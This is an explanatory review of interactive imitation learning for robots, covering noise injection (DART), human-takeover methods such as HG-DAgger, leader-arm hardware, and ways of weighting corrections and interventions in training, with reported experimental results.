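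Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise, from which the program estimated the policy's errors. The person then gave 30 more under each of three conditions, in varying order: no noise, noise with three times the estimated variance, and noise with six times the estimated variance. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, the first 10 and the 30 from one condition. A test rollout succeeded if the robot could identify the bottle and had a clear path to it. A fixed motion then grasped the bottle. The person who judged when to start this motion did not know which policy was running.

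Behaviour cloning succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 79% for DART at the lower noise level and 72% at the higher one. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the higher noise level may have been too strong for people, but the drop is small, about six rollouts in 80 (four teachers, with 20 test rollouts per policy). They also report that the amount of data and the error on held-out demonstrations were similar in all three conditions, which supports the view that the noise helped by reducing covariate shift.

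The study had no DAgger condition, so it cannot show whether people teach better with DART than with DAgger. Combining it with the object-pushing study, in which DAgger-style labels did worse than demonstrations, would not settle this because that study used a different robot and task. The DART study also had no condition with random noise of the same strength, so it cannot show whether fitting the shape of the noise helps when a person is teaching.

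In *Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART*, Laskey, Powers and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of robot to pull a sheet over a half-size bed. A person marked a point on the camera image, and the robot grasped the sheet there and pulled it towards the corner. One network learned to choose the point and another learned to judge whether the pull had worked. DART added noise only to the chosen point, with stronger noise horizontally because the policy's errors were larger in that direction.

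If the noise moved the grasp to a bad place, the pull failed and the person tried again, which is a slower correction than steering against a drift. Pulls failed 27 times during data collection with DART but only twice without noise, so the network that judged success had many more failures to learn from. The demonstrations still ended with the sheet covering 98% of the bed, but each one took about 30 seconds longer.

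After 50 demonstrations, the policy trained with DART covered 98% of the bed, compared with 92% for behaviour cloning. The gap was wider when the researchers put unfamiliar objects such as toys on the bed, at 95% for DART and 78% for behaviour cloning. Each figure is an average of only 10 trials.

### When clean demonstrations are not enough

The quadratic bound of Ross and Bagnell depends on how often the policy's action differs from the teacher's. This works when the policy chooses between a few buttons, but a policy that outputs joint positions almost never matches the teacher exactly, so the error rate ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the size of the errors, using squared distances between the robot's path and the teacher's.

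Errors can grow exponentially. If the physics of a task multiplies every deviation by 1.1 at each step, as can happen when balancing something upright, a deviation of one micrometre grows to about 14 millimetres after 100 steps. A teacher prevents this by correcting deviations early, but demonstrations without added noise rarely show these corrections.

Zhang and colleagues build on a proof by Max Simchowitz and others that no learning method can always overcome this lack of information. On some tasks, any method that uses only clean demonstrations will have an error during the robot's rollouts at least Cᵀ times its error on the demonstrations, for some C above 1. This holds even if the physics is smooth and the teacher recovers well from small disturbances.

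The result applies to the worst case, in which deviations grow by themselves. Many robot arms have a fast inner controller that holds the commanded position, so small deviations die out. For such stable systems, Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy can avoid the problem through action chunking, the common practice of committing to short sequences of actions without checking the state in between. Action chunking requires no change to the demonstrations.

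Unstable systems need different data. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple recipe in which half of the demonstrations are clean and half contain noise of a fixed strength σ, equal in all directions. All the labels are free of noise. If the physics, the teacher and the policy are smooth, the teacher recovers from disturbances, and σ is not too large, then:

error on the robot's rollouts ≤ constant × (T / σ²) × error on the mixed demonstrations

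The growth with T is now linear instead of exponential, and the policy never has to control the robot during data collection. Stronger noise improves the guarantee up to a limit, which depends on how abruptly the physics and the teacher's commands change between states.

This recipe does not fit the noise to the policy's errors. If the physics amplifies deviations in some direction, it also amplifies the noise in that direction, so equal noise produces the most varied data in the directions where errors grow fastest.

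The clean half of the demonstrations also matters because the physics is nonlinear, so noise shifts the average path. A learner trained only on noisy demonstrations cannot learn exactly what the teacher would do on the undisturbed path. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which this causes an error that better fitting cannot remove. In both of DART's experiments with people, the first 10 demonstrations were clean, so the policies had some data of each kind.

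In simulation, a single batch of data with fixed noise performed about as well as DAgger and DART on Half-Cheetah. On Humanoid, the two iterative methods sometimes did worse than fixed noise. These tests all used programmed teachers, so they do not show how much noise a person can handle. The theory also depends on smoothness, which breaks down when a gripper hits a mug and the forces change abruptly. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

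### Newer methods and precise tasks

The best recent evidence on noise with human teachers comes from *Robotic Data Inoculation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Three people taught a robot arm three tasks that leave little room for error: balancing two cubes on top of a third, pushing a USB-C cable through a hole barely larger than its plug, and pulling a keycap off a keyboard. The researchers compared clean demonstrations with demonstrations given under two kinds of disturbance.

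One disturbance was random noise, which shifted each command by up to 1.5 mm along each axis in the cube and cable tasks and up to 3 mm in the keycap task. The other came from a small network that learned during data collection. Neither affected the gripper's opening and closing, because random changes there usually ruin the attempt, so the noise never simulates a policy that opens the gripper at the wrong moment.

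In early trials, people could not react properly when the disturbance changed too often, so Li and colleagues held each disturbance for half a second. The version of DART published in 2017 draws new noise at every step, which would be ten times a second on this arm.

They trained one set of policies by behaviour cloning and another by offline reinforcement learning. In the second set, the policy proposes four short action sequences, and another network, trained on the recorded attempts, picks the most promising one. The average success rates were:

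| Task | Training method | Clean demonstrations | Random noise | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | Behaviour cloning | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Cable | Offline reinforcement learning | 35% | 56% | 67% |
| Cubes | Behaviour cloning | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Cubes | Offline reinforcement learning | 42% | 42% | 59% |
| Keycap | Behaviour cloning | 63% | 69% | 72% |
| Keycap | Offline reinforcement learning | 81% | 67% | 84% |

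Random noise helped with the cable, made almost no difference with the cubes, and had mixed results with the keycap. The drop from 81% to 67% could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 6 and 9 percentage points. Random noise also tended to make people less successful while they were collecting data.

A few millimetres of misalignment topple the cubes, and nearly all failures happen as the robot places and releases them. Part of the problem with random noise was that many of the corrections came afterwards, as the empty gripper moved away. Most corrections came during placing and release when the learned disturbance was used.

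The network that generates the learned disturbance is trained to make the task succeed, using the same growing dataset as the policy. It does this poorly at first, and Li and colleagues expect its mistakes to resemble those of a policy trained on the same data. Later it starts to help, and people eventually succeeded more often with it than without any disturbance. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better demonstrations rather than more recoveries. Li and colleagues chose the strength of the random noise by hand and did not fit the noise to the policy's errors, so their results do not directly test DART.

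Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, object to making people work against noise at all. They also point out that α needs tuning, which can mean repeating all the data collection. In their method, the person gives corrections without added noise. A program estimates the policy's typical error by comparing the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones and by simulating how far the policy would stray. It then shifts the recorded states by noise of that size and generates movements that lead back to the original path.

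In simulations of an arm reaching for an engine lever in a cramped space, this method worked as well as the best of several noise levels tried. The teacher was a path-planning program, so the method's benefit for people is untested. The program can also generate a way back more easily for an arm moving through free space than for one holding a tilted mug, because it would have to predict how the mug moves in the gripper.

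## How human takeover works and what it records

In human takeover, the policy makes its own mistakes, so nobody has to guess their size and direction, which DART requires. The teacher also controls the robot while correcting it, unlike the drone pilot in the DAgger experiment. Kelly and colleagues built HG-DAgger on the assumption that people give better action labels when they keep control for an uninterrupted stretch.

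### The HG-DAgger algorithm

1. Collect ordinary demonstrations and train a first policy on them by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the policy run the robot while the human teacher watches.
3. When the teacher judges that the robot has entered an unsafe state, the teacher takes full control.
4. The teacher steers the robot back to a safe state. The computer records the robot's observations and the teacher's actions during this stretch only.
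5. The teacher hands control back, and the policy carries on.
6. After several rollouts, add the recorded pairs to all the earlier data and train the next policy.
7. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

To write this as an equation, let P be the set of states that the teacher considers safe. The gating function g(x) is 1 if the state x lies outside P and 0 if it lies inside. In round i, the robot's action at step t is:

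πᵢ(xₜ) = g(xₜ) × π_H(xₜ) + (1 − g(xₜ)) × π_Nᵢ(oₜ)

Here π_H is the teacher and π_Nᵢ is the current policy. DAgger's mixture has the same form, except that a random draw replaces the teacher's judgement. The data from round i are the pairs (oₜ, π_H(xₜ)) from all steps where g(xₜ) = 1.

The teacher acts on the full state x, but the policy receives only an observation o. For example, a teacher standing to one side may see that the mug's handle will miss the peg when the robot's cameras can't show the gap. The dataset then pairs the teacher's correction with an image that doesn't show why it was needed.

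Nobody specifies P explicitly, so it depends on the teacher's judgment. HG-DAgger uses the moments of takeover to learn a risk threshold for the trained policy, but the teacher alone decides when to step in.

### An earlier method with corrections

Chernova and Veloso had already combined human corrections with requests from the robot in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014, first published in 2009). Their robot stops and asks the teacher for an action if its state is unlike any in the data or if it is unsure which action to choose. The teacher can also correct an action the robot chose with confidence. The program then pairs the correction with the earlier state in which the robot made the decision. For example, if a car has come too close to the one in front, the teacher can indicate that it should have changed lanes.

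The experiment used a simulated highway, where the car could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. When the teacher chose which states to label but could not correct past actions, the car spent 2.7% of its time in contact with other cars after 1,300 labels. When only the robot chose the states, using thresholds fitted to its past mistakes, the figure was 1.9% after 504 labels. Corrections alone eliminated the collisions after 547 labels, and the full method did so after 703.

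The corrections therefore fixed errors that the robot did not detect. But the researchers had to slow the simulator from 5 frames per second to 2 so that the teacher could correct the robot accurately. Kelly and colleagues also object to the robot's requests, because the requests can switch control back and forth much as DAgger's coin toss does.

### The driving comparison

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behaviour cloning on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy had to weave between them. It received its own car's position, heading and speed, and the distances to the lane edges and to the next obstacle in each lane. It output a steering angle and a speed.

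All three methods started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labels. Each then added about 2,000 labels per round for five rounds. HG-DAgger collected fewer in the last round because by then its policy was avoiding unsafe states without help.

In simulation, the researchers tested the policies from every round on the same eight obstacle layouts. HG-DAgger's collision and road departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods, and DAgger became unstable in its later rounds.

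The study's settings may have put DAgger at a disadvantage. The teacher's share of control, β, started at 0.85 and shrank by 15% each round, so the teacher still controlled about 44% of the steps in the fifth round. Ross and colleagues often had the best results when β dropped to zero after the first round. The comparison shows that takeover beat frequent random switching, but not that it would beat DAgger with the policy in full control.

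The researchers then trained policies on a real car, with a simulated road and simulated obstacles. A safety driver monitored the car while a second driver, who could see the simulated scene, taught the policy using a separate steering wheel and pedals. In tests on five obstacle layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the behaviour cloning policy had one collision and six departures. The HG-DAgger policy also steered more like a person. The distance between its distribution of steering angles and the human one was 21% smaller than for DAgger.

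Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of test data limits the statistical significance of these results, which they treat mainly as a sign that HG-DAgger deserves more testing on real vehicles. The published rates imply that the DAgger and behaviour cloning policies each drove only about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre would drive a kilometre without a collision about 37% of the time, so the difference between zero collisions and one could easily be chance. The gap of six road departures between HG-DAgger and behaviour cloning is harder to attribute to chance.

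### Handing over a robot arm

On the test car, the driver took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Taking over a robot arm is harder. Many people teach robot arms with a leader arm, a copy of the robot's arm that they move by hand while the robot matches its joint angles. This works well for ordinary demonstrations, but a leader arm without active motors stays where the teacher left it while the policy moves the robot.

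Suppose the robot has carried the mug to the rack, but the leader arm still points at the table. If the teacher takes over, the robot swings towards the table to match the leader. The recording then pairs an image of a mug near the rack with a movement the teacher didn't intend, and the next policy may learn to copy it.

A joystick or a 3D mouse sends relative movements, which avoids this jump. But Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compliant Residual DAgger* that people using such devices need a moment to adjust before their corrections become accurate. The problem is worse if the robot is pressing on something when the teacher takes over, because the teacher cannot reproduce the same force at once, so the force jumps even if the position does not.

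One solution is to put motors in the leader arm so that it follows the robot until the teacher needs it. Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCopilot*, built such a system for a two-armed robot on a mobile base. The torque on each leader joint is:

leader torque = αK_p × (robot angle − leader angle) + βK_d × (robot speed − leader speed)

The first term works like a spring that pulls the leader towards the robot's position, and the second damps differences in speed. This β is unrelated to the one in DAgger. While the policy runs, the spring is stiff and keeps the leader closely aligned with the robot. When the teacher takes hold, the robot follows the leader instead. The spring becomes softer, so the leader is easy to move, but the teacher still feels scaled-down forces from the robot. The motors also support the leader's weight, which reduces fatigue.

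In *HACTS*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a simpler leader arm from 3D-printed parts and small motors for $247. It copies only the robot's joint angles and gives no force feedback, so it needs no force sensors. *HACTS* compares the leader to the steering wheel of a self-driving car, which has to turn with the wheels so that a driver can take over smoothly. The teacher takes over with a foot pedal. With JoyLo+, described in *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), the teacher only has to touch the grip.

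Wu and colleagues compared takeovers with plain demonstrations, as did the HACTS team. In each row of the table, both policies learned from the same number of trajectories. The takeover policies also had some plain demonstrations to start from.

| System | Task | Trajectories | Success with demonstrations only | Success with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCopilot | Put metal beams in a bin | 36 | 67% | 78% |
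| RoboCopilot | Carry a beam to a distant bin | 20 | 58% | 92% |
| RoboCopilot | Complete four kitchen steps in a row | 45 | 0% | 30% |
| HACTS | Open a box | 100 | 60% | 80% |
| HACTS | Put a steamed bun in a steamer | 100 | 80% | 90% |
| HACTS | Turn a mug upright | 100 | 60% | 70% |

Takeovers did better in every row, but some of the differences are small. HACTS tested each policy on only 10 rollouts, so a gap of 10 percentage points is a single rollout. In the beam-carrying task, the RoboCopilot operators could also choose starting positions where the policy was failing, which probably accounts for some of the gain. For the HACTS figures in the table, the teacher took over at a set stage of each rollout, whether or not the policy was failing.

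HACTS had a larger advantage when the researchers moved the objects to positions outside the original data. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations then failed every time, while those with 50 takeovers succeeded in 30% to 50% of rollouts. But the teacher recorded the takeovers in the new positions and the demonstrations in the old ones, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from the takeovers and how much from seeing the new positions.

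Both systems' tests support using takeover data. They do not measure how much the motors improve that data, because no test included takeovers with a leader arm that did not follow the robot.

A program can also smooth the handover after it is recorded. In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a robot plugs connectors into sockets. It pauses when the force it measures differs too much from the force it predicted, and a person then demonstrates the correct insertion. A program finds the point on the robot's predicted path closest to the start of the correction. It then bends the stretch before that point to meet the correction, keeping the stretch smooth and close to its original shape.

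The policy can then learn to turn towards the correct path before it fails. Huang and colleagues report an average success rate more than 37% higher than with behaviour cloning and several other ways of using corrections. Their system also includes force prediction and a compliant controller, so the path editing may account for only part of the improvement.

### Correcting the arm without stopping the policy

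In CR-DAgger (Compliant Residual DAgger), by Xu, Hou and colleagues, the policy keeps running while the teacher corrects it, so there is no handover. The teacher holds a handle near the robot's gripper and pushes the arm in the right direction, a form of blended control. The arm yields like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, moves it roughly a centimetre off the policy's path. The teacher can feel where the policy is steering the arm and has to push harder to make a larger correction.

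A key on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends. The computer records the policy's command, the teacher's change to it and the contact force. The force matters because the arm's position alone can be misleading. For example, if the teacher helps press a book against a shelf, the position does not show how hard the robot must push once the teacher lets go.

These recordings train a residual policy, a small network that adds a correction to the output of the original policy:

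executed position = original policy's position + learned correction

The original policy stays unchanged and plans new movements once a second. The residual policy updates its correction 50 times a second using camera images, the arm's position and the measured force. It also predicts the force that contact should produce, which a compliant controller uses as a target.

Xu, Hou and colleagues tested two tasks, with 150 demonstrations for each original policy, 50 episodes of corrections and 20 test rollouts. In the first, the robot slid its fingers under books lying flat on a shelf and stood them upright, and success rose from 40% to 100%. In the second, it fitted a thin belt around two pulleys, and success rose from 20% to 70%.

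They also collected 50 episodes of ordinary takeovers with the same handle. When the teacher took over, the arm went slack and the robot ignored the policy. A residual policy of the same type, trained on these takeovers, had success rates 45 percentage points lower on the books and 30 points lower on the belt. It sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as pulling the fingers back before the book could stand.

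This is more direct evidence that the handover affects the data, because the robot, the handle and the type of policy were the same. But a residual policy suits small corrections to a running policy, whereas HG-DAgger retrains the whole policy. The study also used no motorised leader arm, so it does not show that CR-DAgger would beat RoboCopilot or HACTS.

Force sensing also contributed to the overall gain. CR-DAgger beat the best method without force data by 45 points on the book task and 20 points on the belt task. CR-DAgger needs a reasonable starting policy, and Xu, Hou and colleagues recommend waiting to use it until the original policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time.

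### What takeovers leave out

If the gripper scrapes the rack where the teacher cannot see it and the teacher does not take over, the error is not recorded in HG-DAgger's data. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for settings where a person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

Even when a takeover does follow, the data do not include a label for the action that caused it. Suppose the gripper closes too low on the mug, and the teacher steps in only when the tilted mug is near the rack. The correction shows how to straighten a tilted mug, but not how to avoid tilting it. Chernova and Veloso's corrections can supply the missing label because they go back to the state where the robot made its decision.

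Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied what happens when the teacher steps in late. They model a teacher who adds up the cost of the policy's errors over the last w steps and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance α:

c(sₜ₋w, aₜ₋w) + … + c(sₜ, aₜ) > α

α is higher for a distracted teacher than for an attentive one, though a single serious error can exceed either value. The researchers used a programmed teacher to train HG-DAgger policies for a simulated humanoid on three datasets of equal size. The average reward was 4,165 with short takeover delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. Late takeovers add unusual states to the data, as DART's noise does, but here this did not make up for the missing examples of how to avoid errors.

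Delays also arose naturally when people supervised simulated driving. Some did not react in time, and others waited to see whether the policy would recover. Sometimes they took control too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked people roughly how late each takeover was and used the answers to estimate which earlier actions were risky. On a simulated highway, 85% of HG-DAgger's test drives ended in a crash or with the car off the road. The new method reduced this to 50%, and to 34% when it also learned from unsupervised drives.

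*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined what prompts people to step in. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps, 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers trained a separate network to estimate V(s), the robot's prospects of success from state s, and measured progress over the last k steps as V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ).

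The policy's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. The difference was that progress had stalled or reversed, so a takeover may begin some time after the mistake that led to it. Because HG-DAgger's gating function depends only on the current state, it does not describe this behaviour well.

The corrections scored worse than both the participants' ordinary demonstrations and the actions of a well-trained policy. Part of this difference may come from the measure, which favours the trained policy's way of doing the task. A person might grasp an object from the left when the policy would grasp it from the right, and both can work. Teegavarapu and colleagues note such differences and argue that a policy should use corrections as guidance rather than copy them exactly.

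A teacher who takes over early leaves a different gap in the data. If the teacher always straightens the mug before it reaches the rack, the policy never wedges it against the peg, and the data contain no example of freeing it. In the humanoid test, early takeovers still gave the best results, so a lack of late recovery examples did less harm there than a lack of avoidance examples. Late recovery examples matter more if the trained policy will run unsupervised, because it may then reach states that the teacher always kept it from reaching.

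## How training uses takeovers and the stretches between them

Suppose the robot takes 40 seconds and 300 actions to hang the mug, and the teacher takes over once. The recording has four parts. For the first 160 actions, the robot works without the teacher objecting. For the next 15, about two seconds, the tilted mug moves toward the wrong side of the peg while the teacher decides whether to take over. The teacher then uses 50 actions to straighten the mug, and the robot hangs it with the last 75.

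HG-DAgger trains on the teacher's 50 actions and discards the other 250. But the discarded actions also contain information, because the teacher watched all of them and objected only after the 15. This information is imperfect, because the teacher didn't notice the low grip at action 100 that tilted the mug.

### Giving corrections half the weight

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, proposed intervention-weighted regression (IWR), which trains on the robot's own actions as well as the human's corrections. They were concerned that a policy trained without the robot's actions may change a great deal between rounds. It might approach the rack along a new path and fail somewhere nobody has corrected it. Copying the robot's actions keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it is more likely to reach the states where corrections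 exist.

They describe the teacher as choosing a distribution q of training rollouts that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of log R over q − KL(q‖p)

R is the total reward of a rollout, and p is the distribution of rollouts the current policy produces. The first term favours successful rollouts, while the second keeps the data close to what the policy already does.

This objective doesn't settle how much each action should count. Mandlekar and colleagues reason that people tend to take over at bottlenecks, such as the moment a coffee pod has to enter its holder, where only a precise sequence of actions works. The corrections therefore deserve extra weight. In IWR, half of every training batch comes from corrections and half from everything else, so each human action counts α times as much as any other:

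α = number of other actions / number of human actions during takeovers

With 100 actions from earlier demonstrations added to the mug rollout, α is 350/50 = 7.

The researchers tested IWR on a simulated arm, which operators controlled by moving a smartphone. After three rounds, IWR succeeded in 87% of attempts to insert a rod into a ring, compared with 75% for HG-DAgger. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, IWR averaged 88% and HG-DAgger 70%. The starting policies had succeeded 58% of the time on the rod task and 52% on the coffee-machine task.

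### Discounting the moments before a takeover

IWR also copies the 15 actions that prompted the takeover, whereas Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), removes them from training. Sirius treats a takeover as a sign that the person has stopped trusting the robot, and so as evidence that the robot's actions just before it were bad.

Sirius sorts the data into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, ordinary robot actions, and robot actions just before a takeover. Each action in class c gets the weight

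w = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the class's actual share of the data and P*(c) is the share the engineer wants it to have. Liu and colleagues set P* to 50% for corrections and zero for the actions before a takeover. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot actions get the remainder. The table shows the resulting weights for the mug rollout and the 100 demonstration actions, scaled so that the average weight is 1 for each method.

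| Part of the data | Actions | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier demonstrations | 100 | 2.67 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Robot acting without objection | 160 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Robot just before the takeover | 15 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Human correcting | 50 | 2.67 | 4 | 4 |
| Robot resuming | 75 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real-robot tasks, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot than the best earlier methods. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method and 32 trials of each final policy. In simulation, performance fell when they removed the special treatment of any one class, and was highest when corrections made up half of the weighted data.

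The main weakness is the fixed window of 15 actions, which Liu and colleagues chose because their operator took about two seconds to react. In the mug rollout, the low grip came 75 actions before the takeover began, so Sirius gives it the ordinary weight of 0.43 and the next policy learns to repeat it. A longer window would include the grip but would also discard dozens of good actions. A single operator provided all the data for each task, so other operators may need a different window.

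*MILE* (2025) criticises methods of this kind more generally for assigning weights by rules of thumb, without modelling why a person chose not to intervene. MILE fits such a model alongside the policy.

### Learning what the teacher will tolerate

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues designed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) on the assumption that a teacher who lets the robot carry on thinks each action was good enough, but not necessarily the best.

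EIL learns a cost function Q(s, a), and the policy chooses the action with the lowest cost. A threshold B separates acceptable actions from bad ones. The recording supplies three kinds of constraint:

- If the teacher let the robot carry on, Q(s, a) should be at most B.
- If the action came just before a takeover, Q(s, a) should be above B.
- If the teacher chose action a during a takeover, Q(s, a) should be lower than Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

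The training loss measures how far Q violates them:

- loss for an accepted action = max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- loss for an action before a takeover = max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- loss for a human action = sum over all other actions a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

The total is the first two losses plus λ times the third, where λ sets how much copying the teacher matters. Suppose B = 0 and λ = 1. If Q gives an accepted action a cost of 0.3, the loss is 0.3. If it gives an action just before a takeover a cost of −0.2, the loss is 0.2. If it gives the teacher's correction a cost of 0.1 and only one alternative has a lower cost, −0.1, the loss is another 0.2. The total is 0.7, and training adjusts Q to reduce it.

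For the mug, the 160 accepted actions and the 75 after the teacher hands back control only need to stay below the threshold. The policy can replace them with other acceptable actions, whereas IWR trains it to reproduce them.

Spencer and colleagues extend the regret argument for DAgger to this loss. They describe HG-DAgger as using the third loss alone, and show that a policy trained this way can copy every recovery perfectly and still keep getting into situations that require one. With only the first two losses, the robot can learn from an emergency stop button, without any human corrections.

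Their best-known result comes from a model car, one tenth of full size, that learned to take a sharp corner without hitting anything. It needed a few hundred samples of human control, or about a minute. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, give the details:

| Method | Samples of human control | Total samples | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
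| Behaviour cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

The sample counts are for the point at which each method began to avoid collisions consistently, which behaviour cloning never reached. HG-DAgger reached it with less human control than EIL and half as many samples overall, but EIL drove more smoothly. Most of HG-DAgger's data showed a person swerving away from a wall, and its policy weaved. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches that the person had accepted.

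The one-minute figure would not apply to a robot arm guided by cameras. The car's planner already had 64 short manoeuvres to choose from, and EIL only had to learn to weigh five features, including the distance to the nearest obstacle and the sharpness of the turn. It trained on one corner with one person, whom the researchers had told to intervene as consistently as possible.

The teacher's consistency matters because EIL learns even from the moments when the teacher does nothing. In a simulated racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a programmed teacher that often gave very different scores to similar-looking images. With this teacher, EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first, then stopped improving. In another simulation, a teacher who intervened too readily kept the car from visiting informative states, and one who rarely intervened gave it too little to learn from.

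### Treating a takeover as a penalty

EIL still copies the teacher's corrections. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops that requirement because people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this will brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

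RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) gives the robot's last action before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action a reward of 0. It then trains a policy to incur as few penalties as possible. Training uses the whole recording, but the human's actions serve only as examples of what happens after a given action.

This can trace a takeover back to mistakes that Sirius and EIL miss. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of an action from the rewards that follow, discounting later rewards by a factor γ per step. If γ is 0.99, the penalty at action 175 contributes −0.99⁷⁵, or about −0.47, to the value of the low grip at action 100. A square grip that leads to no takeover has a value of 0. After enough rollouts of both kinds, the algorithm can learn to prefer the square grip, although nobody marked the low one as a mistake.

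This also explains how the robot can surpass its teacher. A clumsy operator may need three attempts to straighten a mug, and a policy that imitates those corrections will learn to be clumsy too. RLIF can instead learn to keep the mug upright from the start. It can surpass the teacher's skill at the controls but not their judgement, because once the teacher never steps in, every reward is 0 and training can't improve the policy further.

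In simulated tasks, Luo and colleagues found that RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best DAgger variant. The gap was larger when the teacher was worse. They also had a person supervise a real robot arm as it learned two camera-guided tasks, one of them an insertion.

These results depend on when the teacher steps in. In one simulated model, the teacher takes over with some probability, such as 95%, whenever the robot's action scores worse than the teacher's by more than a set margin. The scores can come from a better policy than the teacher's own, so the simulated teacher can judge actions better than it can perform them, much as a passenger who can't drive can still recognise bad driving. If takeovers came at random times, good and bad actions would receive the same penalties on average, and the robot couldn't learn which to avoid.

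*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) shows that the rule for when to take over can also limit what a robot learns. In a driving simulator, one programmed teacher took over whenever the learner's action differed from its own, and the learner's car kept following when it came up behind another car. A second teacher took over only when its own action had a higher estimated value than the learner's, and the car trained with this teacher learned to overtake. A person who corrects every unfamiliar move may hold a robot back in the same way as the first teacher.

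*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) analyses a simpler case in which the teacher can only press an emergency stop, with a probability that depends on the state and action. Its experiments also include teachers who react late. The paper focuses mainly on starting policies that have some useful knowledge of the task but are still far from optimal.

RLIF's assumption also conflicts with the finding by Teegavarapu and colleagues that people step in when progress stalls, so RLIF often penalises an action that was not a mistake. The discounted penalty can still reach the earlier mistake, but the algorithm needs more rollouts to identify it.

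Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four people train simulated robots on two tasks with six methods, in 48 runs. RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed, while HG-DAgger made some progress. This reverses the order that Luo and colleagues found with programmed teachers. RLIF might have done better with more training time, but the choice of simulated teacher also seems to matter. Training with a simulated teacher that steps in when progress stalls gave exactly the same ranking of the six methods as training with real people. A simulated teacher that reacts to single bad actions gave a ranking further from the human one. The exact match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had tuned the first teacher on human data and there were only six methods to rank.

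### Adding a reward for the task itself

A reward for hanging the mug keeps the robot learning after the teacher stops stepping in. Discounting makes this reward worth more the sooner the robot earns it, so the robot can become faster than its teacher.

HIL-SERL, introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), combines such a reward with human takeovers on real robots. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), it stores every step in a buffer of online experience and also adds the human's steps to a second buffer that starts with the demonstrations. Training draws on both buffers, so corrections come up more often than their share of the recording, much as in IWR. But the algorithm evaluates each correction by whether it leads to success, and can drop one that works badly. It assumes little about when people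 step in, since the takeover itself earns neither a penalty nor a reward.

Lin and colleagues reran HIL-SERL on five real tasks with one arm, and it succeeded 84% of the time on average. The human intervention rate averaged 54%, ranging from 39% for moving a ring to 77% for folding a towel, which also had the lowest success rate, at 75%. Lin and colleagues were testing their own system for replacing the human, but their figures suggest that reinforcement learning does not by itself free the teacher from work. In the comparison by Teegavarapu and colleagues, HIL-SERL's approach also failed to learn within the budget and required many more interventions than their own method, Q-OIL.

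Q-OIL gives every human-controlled step a small bonus, b, so the robot explores the kinds of action the teacher suggested. The obvious danger is that the robot learns to get into trouble, because trouble brings a teacher and a teacher brings bonuses. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this by training two value estimates towards different targets:

task value target = task reward + γ × next task value

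optimistic value target = task reward + b + γ × next task value

The policy follows the optimistic estimate. Because both targets use the task value for everything after the current step, the bonus raises the value of the correction but not of the actions that led up to the takeover. With a single estimate instead, performance fell as the bonus increased. As the robot improves and people step in less often, the bonus appears less often in the data.

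On real robots, Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other reinforcement learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort. A version for pretrained two-armed policies put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning never completed the full task. One person supervised the training on the three single-arm tasks, so the advantage might not hold for other teachers.

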